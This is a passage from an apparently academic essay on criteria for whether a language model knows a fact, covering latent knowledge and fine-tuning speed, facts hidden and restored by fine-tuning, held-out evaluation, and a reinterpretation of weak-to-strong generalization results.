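Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, provide some evidence that training brings out an answer more easily if the model already gives it on rare occasions. For each of 800 medical terms from a standard catalogue, they sampled 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when asking for the term's identifier, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of an identifier if at least one answer was correct. They then trained it on all 800 pairs of terms and identifiers for 20 passes.

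The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn terms with latent knowledge, compared with 11.4 for the others. By the end, it had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of those without. It also learned terms with stronger traces faster, averaging 1.0 pass for terms it got right in at least 10% of the samples and 3.4 for those with a weaker trace.

Common terms might both leave traces and be easier to learn, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for three measures of how common each term was. After this adjustment, among terms the model had not yet learned, those it had latent knowledge of were still about 2.6 times as likely as the others to be learned at any given point in training. This figure is an average, because the effect changed during training.

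Some effect was to be expected, since an answer that already has some probability needs less of an increase to become the model's first choice. But the study shows that the effect can be large. Its threshold would not work for bioS, because random guessing would produce the right employer at least once in 50 attempts for about 17% of people. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem with the catalogue of nearly 19,000 medical concepts.

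### Four cases

Applying the criteria to specific facts shows where they disagree. The table considers four cases:

- the employer of someone with one fixed-order biography
- the employer of someone who also has only one biography, but in a model that trained on well-documented people too
- a fact that later fine-tuning has hidden
- the full birth date of someone with five reworded and shuffled biographies

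For the hidden fact, the model being tested is the one that exists after the later fine-tuning.

| Criterion | One fixed-order biography | Well-documented people added | Hidden by later fine-tuning | Full birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cued recall | Yes | Yes | Often no | Yes |
| Linear readability | No | More often | Not tested from the name alone | Tested only for the month |
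| Extractability | Almost never | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Unaided statement | Yes, after the start of the biography | Yes, after the start of the biography | Not after the usual prompt | Yes, after "was born on" |
| Low cost | No, with direct questions | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The criteria differ most in the case of the single fixed-order biography. The model has stored the employer and can state it, but only after a prompt that hardly anyone would think to use. Calling the fact either known or unknown without further explanation would be misleading.

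Adding well-documented people to the training data usually makes the original person's employer extractable, even though the text about that person doesn't change. This happens less often if the original people's sentences stay in a fixed order. So whether a model knows a fact in this sense can depend on what it has read about other people. This fits poorly with the view that a fact is a separate item that a model either has or lacks, but it is no problem if knowing includes having a general way to get from names to facts.

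The column for hidden facts combines Palit and colleagues' results for cued recall with Zheng and colleagues' results for questions. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, brief retraining on half of the old questions restored nearly all the answers to the other half. Without a record of the earlier model, a tester might mistake this recovery for new learning. Anyone who claims that a model already knew a fact therefore has to say which version of the model they mean.

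The missing probe result for the full birth date should not be treated as a negative one.

### What fine-tuning added and what a model holds

For claims about what fine-tuning added, the best criterion for whether a model already knew a fact is whether it can answer questions about people left out of the fine-tuning examples, as long as the answers can't be worked out from those examples. Accuracy from guessing is a more important baseline here than the model's score before fine-tuning, because a model that fails to follow the answer format can initially score below guessing.

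With real facts, a similar comparison can give a rough estimate of how much of a model's improvement is new learning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also trained their model on identifiers for 400 terms from a catalogue of genes and tested it on others they had left out. Of the 379 left-out terms that it had initially got wrong, it gave the right identifier for 22, or 5.8%, at some point during the 20 training passes. On the medical terms in the training examples, accuracy rose from 2.8% to 71.9%. The two catalogues differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but most of the improvement on the medical terms was probably new learning, which results on the trained terms alone could not have shown.

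When no suitable held-out facts exist, the next best evidence is how much training the model needs, preferably compared with how much it needs to learn similar facts it could not have encountered. A probe can support the claim that fine-tuning elicited a fact, but can't settle it. Even if the fact was linearly readable before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning examples may have included it, and the model may have learned it again from them.

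A claim about what a model holds needs a more inclusive criterion. The model holds a fact if any method brings it out more often than guessing would, provided the method didn't supply the answer. Cued recall is the obvious place to start when the training text is available, and Calderon and colleagues' encoding tasks are a reasonable substitute when it isn't. Probes and fine-tuned question answering can then add facts that cued recall misses. A more inclusive criterion also makes it harder to show that a model does not hold a fact. Someone trying to show that a model has no dangerous information has to report which prompts, probes and fine-tuning runs failed, and even then can only say that the information is hard to reach by those methods.

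These distinctions affect how to interpret an influential experiment on training strong models with weak supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned large models on answers from smaller, less accurate ones. The large models often became more accurate than the models that had supervised them. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

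(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two thirds of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Burns and colleagues suggested that this was possible because the supervisor only had to elicit what the large model already knew, not teach it a new ability.

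A student that outperforms its supervisor can't merely be copying the answers, but it may not have had the ability before training. In most tasks the examples share a pattern. If the supervisor's mistakes are fairly random, a good learner can pick up the correct pattern from the supervisor's answers and ignore many of the errors, even if the pattern is new to it. The recovered gap would look the same whether the student already had the ability or learned it during training. To tell these apart, researchers could measure how EDL per example changes with the amount of training, or compare the student with a similar model whose pretraining left out the relevant material.

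Planted facts would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could pretrain a model on augmented biographies, fine-tune it on answers about half of the people, with only 60% of those answers correct, and test it on the other half. The names do not predict the held-out answers, so any accuracy above the baseline would have to come from pretraining. If the model scored well above 60%, it would have used facts it had already stored to exceed the accuracy of the answers it was fine-tuned on.
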